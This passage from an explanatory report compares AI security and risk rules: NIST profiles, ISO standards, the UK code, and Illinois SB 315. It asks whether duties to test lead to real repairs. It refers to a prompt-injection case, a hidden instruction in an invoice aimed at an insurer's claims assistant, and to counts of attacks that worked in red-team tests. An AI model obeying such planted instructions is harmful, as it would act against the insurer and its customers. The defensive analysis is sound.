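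NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, reports complaints that the phrase is ambiguous and may obscure where AI changes the risk. NIST would prefer to drop the priorities and replace the phrase with a statement that it found no AI-specific considerations. This would be clearer, but companies would still have to work out the conversion themselves.

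NIST had planned to release a newer draft of the profile in 2026 but had not done so by mid-November. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the new name follows the Trump administration's practice of calling AI "super intelligence".

NIST's draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), released on 22 October, describes how registers for technology risks should feed into the profile that senior managers use. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists AI among these risks, along with privacy, supply chains and others. The draft extends the approach of the IR 8286 series beyond cybersecurity.

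All these documents are voluntary, but Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable care.

### ISO standards, the UK code and Illinois

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, an organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them and keep records of both. The standard includes controls on verifying and validating AI systems, but it doesn't require a penetration test or a set number of attack attempts. A certificate therefore shows that an auditor accepted the management system, but customers still have to ask what the organisation tested.

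ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on applying ISO's general risk management standard to AI. Companies can't be certified against it. A company could use it to design its risk register, but would need another source, such as OWASP's testing guide, to design the tests.

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, companies that build or operate AI systems should analyse threats and manage the risks. Developers should test systems before release and share their findings with operators, who should also test before deployment.

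Of the voluntary documents, the code probably fits the claims assistant best, because the insurer operates a system built around someone else's model. Sharing the findings would give the insurer some of the details that a system card leaves out. But the code does not require a particular format for linking a finding to a register entry.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The insurer isn't a large frontier developer, but its supplier may be. The audit is separate from risk analysis and security testing, but an auditor can check whether a company did both and whether the results of one affected the other.

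| Instrument | Whom it binds, and from when | Risk analysis | Security testing | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Required | Required before release | Partly: tests must help choose the risk measures |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same | Needed to decide what protection is appropriate | Required through Article 9 | None of its own |
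| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, since 2 August 2025 | Required for systemic risks | Required and documented | Partly: tests must help find and reduce systemic risks |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; available since January 2023 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended in outline |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody; preliminary draft of December 2025 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, with no method specific to AI |
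| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification; available since December 2023 | Required for a certificate | No particular test | Records of assessment and treatment |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nobody; available since February 2023 | Guidance | No particular test | General guidance on records |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody by law; code available since January 2025 | Expected | Expected before deployment | Developers should share findings with operators |
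| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | Not set by the audit duty | Not set by the audit duty | An auditor could check it |

Probably none of the AI-specific laws and standards binds the insurer today. The law most relevant to R-07 is ordinary data protection law. In the UK, it already requires companies to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and to test their security measures regularly.

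### Whether the duties lead to repairs

Critics of such duties argue that companies will produce documents for an inspector and leave their systems unchanged. Some compliance checks could allow this. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no checks such as whether a company has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. A company could answer yes whether 6 of 400 attacks had worked or 390 had. An inspector could use this check to find companies that never tested, but not to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

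Writing documents also takes time, often from the same engineers who would make the repairs. The insurer could spend a week describing the invoice attack for several frameworks, when an engineer might have used that time to restrict outgoing mail. How much repair work companies lose this way is unknown, but a company that keeps one good set of records can reuse most of it.

A written finding can be used against the company that commissioned it. The ICO relied heavily on Capita's own test reports when it fined the company. A manager who expects regulators and plaintiffs to read every report may order a narrower test or ask for milder wording. A duty to test reduces this temptation only if it also sets some minimum for what the tests cover.

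Supporters reply that without a duty many companies don't test, and those that do test fail to act on the results. Some evidence supports both points. Many of the practitioners in the survey that ITPro described tested AI systems only on request, and a legal duty would ensure that someone requests testing. Cyentia's repair rates show that many serious findings stay open. But neither source compares companies with and without a legal duty, so the figures don't show that a duty would solve the problem.

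In the best-documented case, Capita, data protection law applied the whole time, but the law, the company's reporting policy and its many tests together were not enough to get the administrator weakness fixed before the attack. The law did allow the ICO to fine Capita, and other companies with open findings may have taken notice, though one case can't show how many did.

Direct evidence of the AI rules' effects will take years to gather. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. Article 55 of the EU Act has applied since 2025, but it covers only a few developers, and their models and safeguards have changed so quickly that the law's effect would be hard to isolate.

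Present evidence suggests that duties will probably increase the number of tests and records, with a smaller and less certain effect on repairs. That effect probably depends on whether someone has to make a decision after reading the results. Article 9 is promising because it requires a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable. Capita never recorded such a judgement about its administrator weakness. A deadline would be stronger still. In 2021 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. Requiring a fix by a set date would be harder for prompt injection, which has no patch, but a law could set a deadline for deciding what to do about a finding.

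Besides checking that a test report exists, auditors could pick ten serious findings and ask which register entry each one changed, who decided on the treatment, and what the retest found. For the hidden invoice instruction, the insurer could answer all three questions from its R-07 entry and the retest record. An insurer that had only filed the test report could not answer the first question.
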